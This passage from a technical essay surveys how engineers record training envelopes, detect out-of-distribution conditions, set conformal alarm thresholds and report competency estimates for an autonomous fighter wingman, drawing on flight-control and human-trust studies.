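Next, engineers record which values of each variable occurred in training. Most of these are in the simulator's settings. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) lists such settings for ten stages of training an aircraft to intercept a target that it tracks by camera. The average camera dropout grew from 0.20 seconds in the first stage to 0.70 seconds in the last. The maximum starting distance grew from 60 to 120 metres, then fell to 100 and 80 metres in the last two stages because the camera was too noisy at long range to detect the target reliably. Dropouts averaged 0.70 seconds only in those two stages, so the policy never trained with that average and 120-metre starts together. A record of only each variable's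 range would not show this gap.

A system made of several networks needs a separate record of training conditions for each network. In PHANG-MAN, Pope and colleagues trained the control-zone network from the widest range of starting positions, and the two shooter networks mostly from positions in which one aircraft could already hit the other. The selector can give control to a shooter network in a neutral position, where that network has had much less training than the agent as a whole.

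Engineers then look for combinations that nobody has tried. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, set out a method for this. Engineers merge variables that describe nearly the same condition, work out which variables depend on each other, and remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. They divide each remaining variable into bins, choosing the width according to how critical the variable is. A combination of bins counts as covered once at least one test has fallen inside it. The measure

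coverage = covered combinations ÷ all remaining combinations

has to reach 1. Until it does, the method produces a list of untried combinations, which become the next tests.

Stefani and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system under development that advises pilots on climbing and descending. Four of its five variables are the relative height, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft and the time to their closest approach. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32 and 60 bins gives 6.1 million combinations, and the 1.97 million states recorded in earlier work could cover less than a third of them. However, many combinations don't matter for safety. For example, two aircraft far apart in height cannot collide if their closest approach is a few seconds away. The method cut the space by about 60 per cent while keeping every combination relevant to safety.

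A covered combination can still be dangerous, and Stefani and colleagues call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee. After one successful run, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95 per cent. After 300 successes in a row, the bound is 1 per cent, as with PHANG-MAN and the hard deck. Seven variables with five bins each make 78,125 combinations, so 300 runs of each would take 23 million engagements. A large computing cluster could simulate that many, but no flight-test programme could fly them, so most of any envelope has to rest on simulation.

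### An envelope for the wingman

Suppose the imagined wingman's team has done this work. A shortened version of its envelope could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Variable | Training | Testing | Envelope | Check in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 5,000–40,000 ft | 5,000–30,000 ft | 5,000–30,000 ft | Direct |
| Airspeed | 250–600 knots | 300–550 knots | 300–550 knots | Direct |
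| Distance to opponent | 500 ft–10 miles | 500 ft–6 miles | 500 ft–6 miles | Direct |
| Age of opponent's last reported position | 0–1.0 s | 0–0.5 s | 0–0.5 s | Direct |
| Opponents | One, of two types | One, of one type | One, of the tested type | Number from sensors, type from the exercise plan |
| Permitted area | Rectangles 20–60 miles wide | Rectangles 30–60 miles wide | Rectangles 30–60 miles wide | Before take-off |
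| Below 8,000 ft with a position older than 0.3 s | Never tried | Never tried | Outside | Direct |
| Opponent's manoeuvres | Scripted opponents and self-play | Six pilots | No limit can be written | Estimated |

The envelope follows the testing column because testing shows how well the policy performed, while training shows only where it has practised. One row excludes low flight with old position data, even though the envelope allows each condition separately.

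### Explicit limits and unfamiliarity

The monitor can check most of these rows by comparing a measurement with a limit. Dario and colleagues note that such rules are simple enough to verify and certify. But the rules work only if the aircraft can measure the variable. The ODD in the runway study required clear daylight and good weather, but the image records contained no weather data, so the researchers' monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude. The wingman has a similar problem with the number of opponents. If its sensors miss a second aircraft, the monitor will not detect that the wingman is outside the envelope.

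The opponent's manoeuvres have no limit to check, so the monitor needs out-of-distribution detection, which estimates whether a situation is unlike the policy's training data. A detector computes a single score from the current state, or the last few states, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran et al., 2025) points out that a policy can leave its training distribution in two ways. It may reach states it seldom met in training, or its actions may have different effects in familiar states, for example because ice on the wings has changed how the aircraft turns. A detector can be good at noticing one and poor at noticing the other.

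### How the main detectors work

**Distance from the training data.** A common version is the Mahalanobis distance, which in its squared form is

score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current values and μ is the list of their averages in the training data. Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each value varies and how the values vary together, so the distance can flag an unusual combination of two ordinary values. Suppose the wingman is flying two standard deviations faster and two standard deviations higher than its training average. If speed and height were unrelated in training, the score would be 2² + 2² = 8. If the aircraft usually flew faster when it was higher, with a correlation of 0.8, the score would be only 4.4. With that same correlation, flying equally fast but two standard deviations lower than average would score 40.

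This formula treats the training data as one oval cloud. If the data form two clusters with nothing between them, a state in the gap gets a low score. A density estimate, which measures how much training data lies near the current state, can represent separate clusters but becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows.

**Disagreement within an ensemble.** Engineers train several networks to make the same prediction, such as the next state of the aircraft, each from different starting weights and on a different random sample of the training data. The score is the average squared difference between their predictions and the mean prediction:

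score = (1/M) × Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

M is the number of networks, ŝₘ is the prediction of network m, and s̄ is the mean prediction. Suppose five networks predict the wingman's turn rate. In a familiar state they predict 11.9, 12.0, 12.0, 12.0 and 12.1 degrees per second, which gives a score of 0.004. In an unfamiliar state they predict 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, which have the same mean but a score of 8. Training makes the networks agree only where there are data.

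*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector based on this effect, which uses an agent's uncertainty about its expected reward. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compares three ways of measuring uncertainty and finds that ensembles detect out-of-distribution inputs best. But networks trained on the same data can produce the same wrong answer.

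**Prediction error of a learned dynamics model.** A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the command. The detector waits for the next state and measures how wrong the prediction was. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used such errors to notice when a system had started to behave differently. A later version, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), has several networks each draw several possible next states, and scores only the closest one:

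score = smallest ‖s − ŝ‖² over all draws

Here s is the state that actually followed and ŝ is a drawn prediction. Using the closest draw stops ordinary randomness from raising the score.

Because this detector uses what happened after the command, it can respond to a jammed control surface while each state, taken alone, still looks normal. It can miss a situation that is new to the policy but easy to predict. If an opponent leads the wingman into a bad geometry through ordinary turns, the prediction errors may stay small throughout because those turns follow the usual laws of motion.

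Prashant and colleagues compared detectors on four simple simulated control tasks. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their own detector, an ensemble that reconstructs each new state given the previous one, reached between 0.76 and 0.88 overall. On a simulated four-legged robot, the detector of Sedlmeier and colleagues reached 0.88 on unfamiliar states but only 0.38, worse than guessing, when the physics had changed.

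### Detection and false-alarm rates

Two sets of experiments from 2026 report the false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. In July, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then introduced nine kinds of fault, each a third of the way through a run. For each detector, they chose the threshold that caught 95 per cent of the moments after the fault began and measured the percentage of normal moments that also exceeded it. A detector no better than chance would flag about 95 per cent of normal moments too.

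| Fault | Lowest false-alarm rate | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise, sensor dropout or shuffled readings | 0% | Statistics of recent readings |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.6% | Density |
| Stronger response to every command | 17% | PEDM |
| The same change, growing gradually | 49% | PEDM |
| Stuck control | 51% | Density |
| Changed response to one command only | 76% | Statistics of recent readings |
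| Delayed sensor data | 85% | PEDM |

The detectors found gross sensor faults almost perfectly but hardly detected delayed data at all, because a position from a moment ago still looks normal. This is a good reason to check data directly where possible. If position reports carry a time stamp, for example, the wingman's monitor can read their age without a detector. Mild changes were also much harder to detect than large ones. In one series of tests, PEDM's false-alarm rate for the stronger response was 17 per cent at the largest change and 70 per cent at the smallest.

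Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew compared fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task, in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). They set an alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from normal runs, so nearly every detector raised an alarm at about 5 per cent of moments in normal runs. The delays in this table are for that threshold.

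| Detector | False alarms when catching 95% of abnormal moments | Average delay before the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 39% | 53 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | 35% | 27 steps |
| PEDM | 22% | 13 steps |
| The study's new detector | 13% | 11 steps |

The new detector, which belongs to the same family as PEDM, combines a model that predicts the next state with one that works backwards to the previous state, and averages the result over 20 steps. Mittag and colleagues recommend a simpler version without the backward model because it did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner. Computing speed should not be an obstacle for the new detector or PEDM. The new detector took about 2 microseconds per step and PEDM about 220, while a policy that issues 50 commands a second has 20,000 microseconds between commands.

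These averages are probably optimistic for an aircraft. They cover only the four faults that the researchers could control in all six tasks, and three of those are gross sensor faults. They exclude delayed data and changes tied to one command. None of the six tasks has an opponent who learns, so the averages mostly measure how well the detectors identify broken equipment.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of detector. In the July tests, PEDM ranked abnormal moments better than any other detector, but its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data. With that threshold, PEDM took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm, and for some faults it never did. The November threshold gave much faster alarms but more false ones. At ten checks a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a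 designer would need further rules to connect such a score to the fallback.

A published detection rate can be misleading if it doesn't account for when the fault occurred. Scores often drift upwards during a normal run, so a detector can appear to detect a fault only because the fault came late. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, eight of the fifteen detectors flagged the nonexistent fault. They therefore compare each faulty run with a normal run at the same moment. They also correct the score for its usual value at each step, which shortened the detection delay by 16 steps. That correction may help less in a dogfight, where events don't follow a standard timetable.

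### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a known false-alarm rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. Engineers collect scores from n normal cases that they did not use to build the detector, and sort them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the target false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration scores and a 1 per cent target, k = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score.

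If a new normal case is of the same kind as the 999 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a 1 per cent chance. With 99 calibration scores, the threshold would be the largest of them, and with fewer, no finite threshold can guarantee to keep that chance to 1 per cent.

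The guaranteed false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is an average over calibration samples and engagements. The true rate depends partly on which scores happen to be in the calibration sample. With 999 independent scores, it will lie between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent in 95 out of 100 calibrations. The rate can also differ between types of engagement. If nine in ten engagements take place at high altitude and have a rate of 0.5 per cent, the rest can have a rate of 5.5 per cent and the average will still be 1 per cent.

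The guarantee also covers only false alarms. Prashant and colleagues describe their conformal detector as guaranteeing a rate of true detections, but they calibrate it only on data from the training environment. Those data show how high normal scores go, not how high abnormal scores will be, so they cannot by themselves guarantee that the detector catches any given share of abnormal cases.

To control missed detections, engineers need examples of failure. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) collects states in which a learned power-grid policy does clearly worse than a reference policy, then sets the threshold low enough that all but a chosen share of them trigger the fallback. For the wingman, engineers could collect engagements that it lost in simulation. The chosen detection rate would apply only to failures like those collected, and a new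 opponent may cause other kinds.

Conformal prediction can also put a margin around a forecast. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) ranks prediction errors instead of unfamiliarity scores, and the monitor checks the worst case inside the margin. Suppose the 990th smallest of 999 errors in predicting the wingman's height is 300 feet. If the model predicts 5,200 feet, the worst case is 4,900 feet, which is below the range floor, so the monitor overrides the policy.

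### Dependent moments and changed conditions

The counting argument requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case could swap places without changing the probabilities. Consecutive moments of a flight don't meet this condition. At 50 scores a second, a detector produces 999 scores in about 20 seconds, but they all come from one engagement with one opponent, so for most purposes they count as a single case.

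The usual remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. An engineer can record the highest score from each of 999 separate normal engagements and set the alarm threshold at the 990th smallest of these maxima. If a new normal engagement is exchangeable with these, the chance that it raises any alarm is at most 1 per cent. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a refined version for robots, with a threshold that changes over the course of a run, and limits the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm. Calibrating on whole runs requires far more data and raises the threshold, which delays alarms. According to the paper, exchangeability also holds only approximately when the robot gets a task absent from the calibration runs.

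Researchers have developed several ways to handle new cases that differ from the calibration cases. Each needs some other information or weakens the guarantee.

If engineers know how the likelihood of each kind of case will change, they can reweight the calibration cases to match. For example, if low-altitude engagements will be twice as common relative to the rest, each low-altitude score counts double. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the difficulty of estimating these changes, particularly with many variables, as a major obstacle to using such methods in practice.

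Robust conformal prediction requires only a limit on the size of the change. One measure of size is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. Suppose this is at most 0.5 percentage points, as it would be if up to one case in 200 were of an entirely new kind. The engineer can then keep the 1 per cent guarantee by calibrating for 0.5 per cent, which moves the threshold from the 990th to the 995th score. If the change could be 1 point or more, no finite threshold preserves the guarantee. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) similarly notes that the amount of data, the permitted failure rate and the size of the change restrict one another.

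An opponent can easily exceed any such limit. The opponent in the earlier worked example changed the frequency of a bad geometry by about 90 percentage points. An opponent can also look for situations where the policy fails but the score stays below the threshold, and a guarantee about false alarms does not prevent that.

Adaptive conformal prediction does without a limit on the change. It adjusts the permitted error rate after every result:

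next rate = current rate + γ × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last error was larger than the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a 1 per cent target and γ = 0.005, a single miss cuts the permitted rate to about 0.5 per cent, which widens the margin. It then takes 99 results without a miss to restore the permitted rate. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) notes that this method can handle any change, but with a slightly weaker guarantee than the robust version.

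The weaker guarantee covers only the average over a long sequence, which matters in combat because misses can still fall in the few seconds that decide the engagement. The method also needs prompt feedback on whether its forecasts were right. That feedback arrives within a second for a forecast of the opponent's position one second ahead, but only at the end of the engagement for a forecast of who will win. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) applies an adversarially robust form of conformal prediction to planning where other agents react. An opponent free to choose anything the range rules allow is a harder case than a change of limited size.

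### Familiar failures and unfamiliar successes

A network can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations could miss some failures and flag some correct outputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it catches wrong outputs.

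PHANG-MAN probably made some errors in familiar situations. In evaluation, it fought an early version of itself and two of its own shooter networks, and Pope and colleagues had used both kinds of opponent in training. The starting positions closely resembled those of earlier trial events. The agent still lost 57 of 300 matches. Some of these losses may not have been errors, since an aircraft that starts with the opponent behind it can lose despite flying well. But a detector of unfamiliar situations would probably not have raised an alarm in any of them.

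*Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an opposite example. Its policy learned aerobatic manoeuvres from a starting height of 4,000 feet, but it could also fly a loop at other heights without further training, probably because a loop takes the aircraft through a wide range of heights and the policy had practised at many of them. An envelope based on starting height alone would have been too narrow, and a monitor using it would have stopped a working policy.

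In a hypothetical set of 1,000 practice engagements, 900 are familiar and 100 are not. The policy fails in 5 per cent of the familiar ones (45 failures) and 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones (20 failures). A detector that flags every unfamiliar engagement and no familiar ones triggers the fallback 100 times. It catches 20 of the 65 failures and interrupts 80 engagements that the policy would have handled. Failure is four times as likely in an unfamiliar engagement, but most failures happen in familiar ones because there are so many more of them.

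In experiments on standard datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that ranking monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs does not identify the one that best detects errors. The wingman's team should therefore record the outcome of each simulated engagement with its monitor scores, and choose the monitor whose alarms best match the failures.

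## Estimating the chance of success and reporting it to the supervisor

Engineers can estimate the wingman's chance of success by simulating the engagement many times from its current state, with the learned policy flying, and counting the outcomes. This is more direct than relying on an alarm about unfamiliar conditions, which does not measure the chance of success. The supervisor can then compare the estimate with what the task requires.

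DARPA addressed this problem in a programme, now complete, called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). According to DARPA's *CAML* page, learning systems can perform well in conditions like those of their training, but they do not indicate how complete that training was for a given task or how likely they are to succeed. The programme aimed to make systems report both, so that people could choose the right system for a mission and decide how much autonomy to allow it.

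### The five factors of machine self-confidence

Factorized machine self-confidence (FaMSeC) is a framework for producing such reports. Machine self-confidence is a set of scores that estimate how well a system will do a task, judged by a standard that a person has chosen. FaMSeC calculates these scores from information the system already produces while planning, whereas an earlier scheme required experts to assign them by hand for every situation. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes five factors, each of which scores a different part of the decision process.

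| Factor | Question | Possible evidence for the wingman |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the system translate the user's instructions correctly? | Whether the rewards favour what the supervisor asked for |
| Model and data validity | Does the system's model match what it observes? | Simulated turn rates compared with measured ones |
| Solver quality | Is the method of choosing actions good enough for this task? | The policy's results compared with those of a slower, better one |
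| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results acceptable? | The results of simulated engagements |
| Historical performance | How did earlier attempts at similar tasks go? | Records of earlier flights on the range |

The factors depend on one another. An outcome forecast uses the system's model, so a high outcome score is weak evidence of success if the model is poor. Israelsen and colleagues illustrate another dependence with a simulated delivery truck that has to cross a road network without being caught by a motorcycle gang. The outcome score was −1, the lowest possible, both on a map with no escape route and on an easy map where the planning software had not finished working out its policy. The solver-quality score can distinguish the two cases, which matters to a supervisor because better software would help only in the second.

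Israelsen and colleagues calculate solver quality by training a model to predict the results of a slow, trusted planner in many versions of the task, then comparing the deployed planner's results with that prediction. Alignment with user intent is much harder to calculate, and they know of no technique for checking whether a model covers all of a user's goals.

Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons not to report the policy's own estimate of its expected reward, even though this would be simpler and many learned policies already compute it. Expected reward is an average, which hides the spread of results, so a policy that always earns 100 points looks the same as one that earns 300 half the time and loses 100 the other half. Engineers can also rescale all the rewards without changing the policy's behaviour, so the number has no fixed meaning for a supervisor.

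### Scoring the simulated outcomes

The generalized outcome assessment (GOA) is a version of the outcome factor that works with any results a person can rank. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, calculate it from a set of rollouts, each of which is one simulated run from a given starting state. They sort the results into classes, numbered from worst to best, and the user chooses the lowest acceptable class, m. The score is

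score = (U − L) ÷ (U + L)

U = Σ (z − m + 1) × P(z), over all classes z from m upwards

L = Σ (m − z) × P(z), over all classes z below m

Here P(z) is the share of rollouts that ended in class z. U adds up the acceptable results, giving more weight to those further above the minimum. L adds up the unacceptable results, giving more weight to those further below the minimum. The score runs from −1, when every rollout is unacceptable, to +1, when every rollout is acceptable.

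Suppose the imagined wingman's computer runs 25 rollouts of the coming engagement, and the supervisor will accept a draw.

| Class | Result | Rollouts | Share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wingman shot down | 3 | 0.12 | 2, in L |
| 2 | Wingman driven off | 5 | 0.20 | 1, in L |
| 3 | Draw | 12 | 0.48 | 1, in U |
| 4 | Opponent shot down | 5 | 0.20 | 2, in U |

U is 0.48 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.88, and L is 0.20 × 1 + 0.12 × 2 = 0.44. The score is (0.88 − 0.44) ÷ (0.88 + 0.44), or 0.33. If the supervisor needed a win, the score from the same rollouts would be −0.72. If being driven off were also acceptable, it would be 0.87. If all three scores were shown, the supervisor would not have to choose a standard in advance.

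In this example, 68 per cent of the rollouts ended acceptably, so the score of 0.33 is not the chance of success. The score would also be 0.33 if the wingman won half its engagements and was driven off in the other half, or if it drew 80 per cent and was shot down in 20 per cent. A supervisor might judge those two prospects very differently. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity. An obvious remedy is to show the percentages of acceptable results and of the worst result next to the score.

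The ranking also affects the score. Neighbouring classes are always one step apart, so the difference between a draw and being driven off counts the same as the difference between being driven off and being shot down. If engineers split one class into two, the weights change even though the wingman flies as before, so they should settle on the classes before they compare versions of a policy.

With only 25 rollouts, the 68 per cent share of acceptable results has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 48 to 83 per cent. By a similar approximation, the score could lie between about −0.1 and 0.7. That range includes scores that Conlon and colleagues would report to the supervisor as "fair", "good" and "very good". Estimating the share to within 5 percentage points either way would take about 335 rollouts.

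### A simulated surveillance aircraft

Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of 2.6 metres. The drone had 60 seconds to fly within 25 metres of as many of six targets as possible while saving battery and staying clear of the ground. A neural network trained on 40,000 one-minute flights with random commands predicted how the drone would respond to its controls. A planner used those predictions to compare sequences of commands, then carried out the first command of the best sequence before planning again. PHANG-MAN's networks issue commands without such a planner, but engineers can score either kind of system from its rollouts.

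The study ran 25 rollouts in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of 7.07 metres per second. It then worked out how the system would answer questions a supervisor might ask before launch.

| Outcome | Average in calm air | Average in wind | Question | Confidence in calm air | Confidence in wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% | 27% | At least 40%? | Very good | Very bad |
| Time to first target | 17 s | 16 s | Within 20 s? | Very good | Very good |
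| Targets visited | 3 | 2.5 | At least 3? | Very good | Fair |
| Targets visited | 3 | 2.5 | At least 4? | Very bad | Very bad |

Wind made the results worse and less predictable. In calm air the drone almost always visited three targets, while in wind it visited between zero and four. Wind sometimes carried the drone to the first target sooner, but in other runs the drone arrived only in the last few seconds. The label "very good" for arrival within 20 seconds does not show those late arrivals.

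The score responded sensibly to a known change in conditions, but Conlon and colleagues calculated it from simulated runs and did not compare it with separate missions, so the results don't show how accurate the forecasts are. Even with a perfect score from 25 rollouts, the true failure rate could be as high as 11 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Forecasting during a dogfight

Each set of 25 rollouts took an average of 46.7 seconds on a laptop, while analysing the results took half a millisecond. That delay hardly matters before take-off, but in a dogfight the forecast would be long out of date when it arrived. In 47 seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers almost 12 kilometres, and one turning at 12 degrees a second completes one and a half circles.

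Running the rollouts in parallel could remove much of this delay. Each one-minute rollout took about 1.9 seconds, so 25 processors could in principle finish the whole set in about that time. However, the drone's simulation advanced in steps of one second. A policy that issues 50 commands a second, as PHANG-MAN does, needs 3,000 decisions for the same minute, and the simulator must also simulate an opponent. Engineers could shorten the forecast to the next ten seconds, but many engagements would still be undecided by then.

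Another approach is to make a new forecast only when something unexpected happens. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) tested this on a wheeled robot. The robot stores the positions predicted by its rollouts and compares them with its actual position every second, using the surprise index, which is the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed. For example, if the predicted positions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre and the robot is 2 metres from the mean, the index is 0.046, because 4.6 per cent of the distribution lies further from the mean. A low index triggers a new set of rollouts, which are slower to compute than the index. This is a form of out-of-distribution detection.

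In simulation, the index averaged 0.88 when the robot's model included a patch of rough ground, 0.16 when the model left it out, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the path. In the corresponding tests with a real robot, sandbags and a cardboard box, the averages were 0.91, 0.60 and 0.26. Each check took 0.003 seconds, while a new forecast took 46 seconds. A more sensitive trigger kept the forecasts more accurate but made the robot spend more of its time on them.

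The researchers also ran ten demonstrations in which a box blocked the real robot's route. The robot stopped, ran its forecast and displayed "very bad confidence", and the supervisor drove it around the box by remote control. After the supervisor handed control back, the robot ran another forecast and displayed "very good confidence", so the supervisor let it drive on to the goal. The supervisor was the study's first author, so the demonstrations show that the parts work together but give little evidence about how an ordinary user would respond.

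Conlon, Acharya and colleagues point out that a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop while its computer works. Until the wingman has a new forecast, the old one may be badly wrong. The display should therefore show the forecast's age, or remove the forecast as soon as the surprise index falls too low.

Engineers could avoid rollouts in flight by running millions beforehand and training a network to predict their results from the current state. The network would make each prediction in a fraction of a second, but its predictions would be much like KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, which gave almost no warning of its defeats.

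### The forecast needs a model of the opponent

Every simulated rollout of a dogfight needs a rule for how the opponent flies. The drone in the surveillance study faced only wind, but in the delivery-truck example a gang chases the truck, and Israelsen and colleagues describe how the gang could invalidate a forecast. If fuel became expensive, the gang might give up chases early or wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape. The truck's model contains neither strategy, so its rollouts would still show the old kind of chase.

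Suppose the wingman gets an acceptable result in 85 per cent of rollouts against copies of its own policy, but in only 30 per cent against an opponent trained to exploit it. The forecast is 85 per cent if the simulator contains only the copies, and 57.5 per cent if engineers give the two opponents equal weight. More simulation cannot determine the right weights, because they depend on the actual opponent. Reporting the two figures separately, each with a description of the opponent it assumes, would be more honest, though a busy supervisor may have time to read only the lower one.

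Engineers can find out how good the forecasts are by comparing them with results. A set of forecasts is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the engagements given an 80 per cent chance of success do succeed. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the wingman's forecast is 80 per cent in each of ten engagements. If it succeeds in eight, the Brier score is 0.16. If a new opponent beats it in seven, the score is 0.46, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50 per cent. Lower is better, but a low Brier score does not mean that the policy is good. A policy that always loses, with a forecast of zero every time, gets a perfect score of 0.

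CAML asked its research teams to measure accuracy. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the teams also had to check whether their systems had captured every factor that affects performance, whether the effect of each factor was known, and whether performance stayed at the stated level. An unknown opponent makes it especially hard to establish that every factor has been captured.

### How people respond to confidence reports

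An accurate forecast is useful only if it helps the supervisor make better decisions. Researchers call a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. A supervisor who trusts the wingman too much leaves it in fights it will lose, and one who trusts it too little keeps taking over when there is no need.

The largest study described here used the delivery truck. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises its results for 255 people recruited online. Each participant decided 40 times whether to send out the truck or cancel the delivery. They were rewarded for successful deliveries, with a heavy penalty for each captured truck and a light one for each cancellation. Participants saw the outcome score, the solver-quality score, both or neither. The reports had a strong positive effect on participants' total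 scores and a weaker one on their stated trust, but hardly changed how long they took to decide.

That is encouraging for simple decisions before a task starts. But the scores relied on the assumption that the truck's model of the task was correct, which would be hard to justify when the opponent is human.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested what happens when reports are wrong. Their 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, and could drive it themselves, let it drive or abort the task. Some participants saw accurate reports, based on 100 simulated runs, and others saw reports picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks without reports. Participants failed significantly less often with the accurate reports than with none, but they also aborted more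 often.

The extra aborts may or may not have been good decisions. Participants lost three points for aborting and five for failing, so for someone who let the robot drive, aborting was the better choice only if the chance of failure was above 60 per cent. Breaking off also has a downside for the wingman, so a report that mainly turns defeats into withdrawals is not necessarily worth having.

Participants tended to follow the reports, driving more themselves when the report was bad and letting the robot drive more when it was good, even though some of the reports were random. The accurate reports raised stated trust only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant, while a robot that drove well raised it a great deal. However, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), another paper on an online navigation study, reports increased trust, better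 performance and better choices about when to let the robot drive.

Confidence figures may raise trust even when they are uninformative, which is a further reason for caution. For a master's thesis, *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wolff (2022) studied 66 volunteers who searched a simulated disaster site with a robot they believed was autonomous but that a researcher secretly controlled. The robot recommended medical help for each victim, and 70 per cent of its recommendations were correct. In one of the two missions, it also gave a confidence figure for each victim. The figures averaged 70 per cent but varied at random, so they could not help participants spot a bad recommendation. Participants still trusted the robot more when they saw the figures, but Wolff found no clear relationship between the figures and how often participants followed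 the recommendations.

These studies suggest that a report can improve decisions or mislead people, depending on its quality. A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence that a report works. The wingman's team should test its display with accurate reports, misleading reports and no reports, and measure whether supervisors intervene in the right engagements. None of the participants was flying a fighter during these studies, so the team would also need to test the display with pilots who are flying their own aircraft at the same time.

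### Search's proposal for supervising agents

Greg Search is an Air Force test pilot and was the service's first pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A. Search (2026) argues in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that the Air Force needs a manual for supervising autonomous agents that applies to every aircraft they fly. Existing manuals cover normal and emergency procedures for each type of aircraft, but Search says no current guidance teaches operators to judge whether an agent that surprises them is working well or has gone wrong.

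Search would first rate each task by how difficult it is for the agent, which may have little to do with how difficult it is for a person. A pilot with 20 years of experience supporting ground troops in an F-16 might struggle to switch to bombing missions in a B-2. An agent trained to support ground troops over a rectangular area might switch to a strike mission more easily than it could adapt to an area of another shape. Search therefore recommends rating small tasks, such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon release, and comparing the conditions expected that day with those in the agent's training.

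Search also suggests replacing intuition with measured probabilities, by using simulators to produce a heat map of how reliably the agent performs each task in different conditions. For the wingman, engineers could build one from the same combinations of height, speed and sensor delay that define its confidence envelope. He warns that sensor data may be worse in combat than in training, and that an agent with perfect training data can still fail because of a bug in its latest update. Engineers should therefore label each heat map with the software version it describes.

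The third part of the proposal concerns the supervisor's attention. Search writes that someone landing a drone with a joystick can control only one, while someone managing patrols in fixed areas might handle hundreds. He would rate a task as more difficult when it requires commands more often than the operator can give them. His example is a fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy who can send a command only once every five minutes. That is as long as a whole match in the AlphaDogfight Trials, so the pilot cannot supervise a dogfight from moment to moment, however good the confidence report is.

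Search once had to override an inappropriate turn during a test flight, but still warns against treating every surprise as a fault. Supervisors of agents have to expect "machine behavior that is both correct and unexpected". An operator who rejects everything unfamiliar loses the main benefit of an agent, the chance that it will find solutions nobody had thought of.

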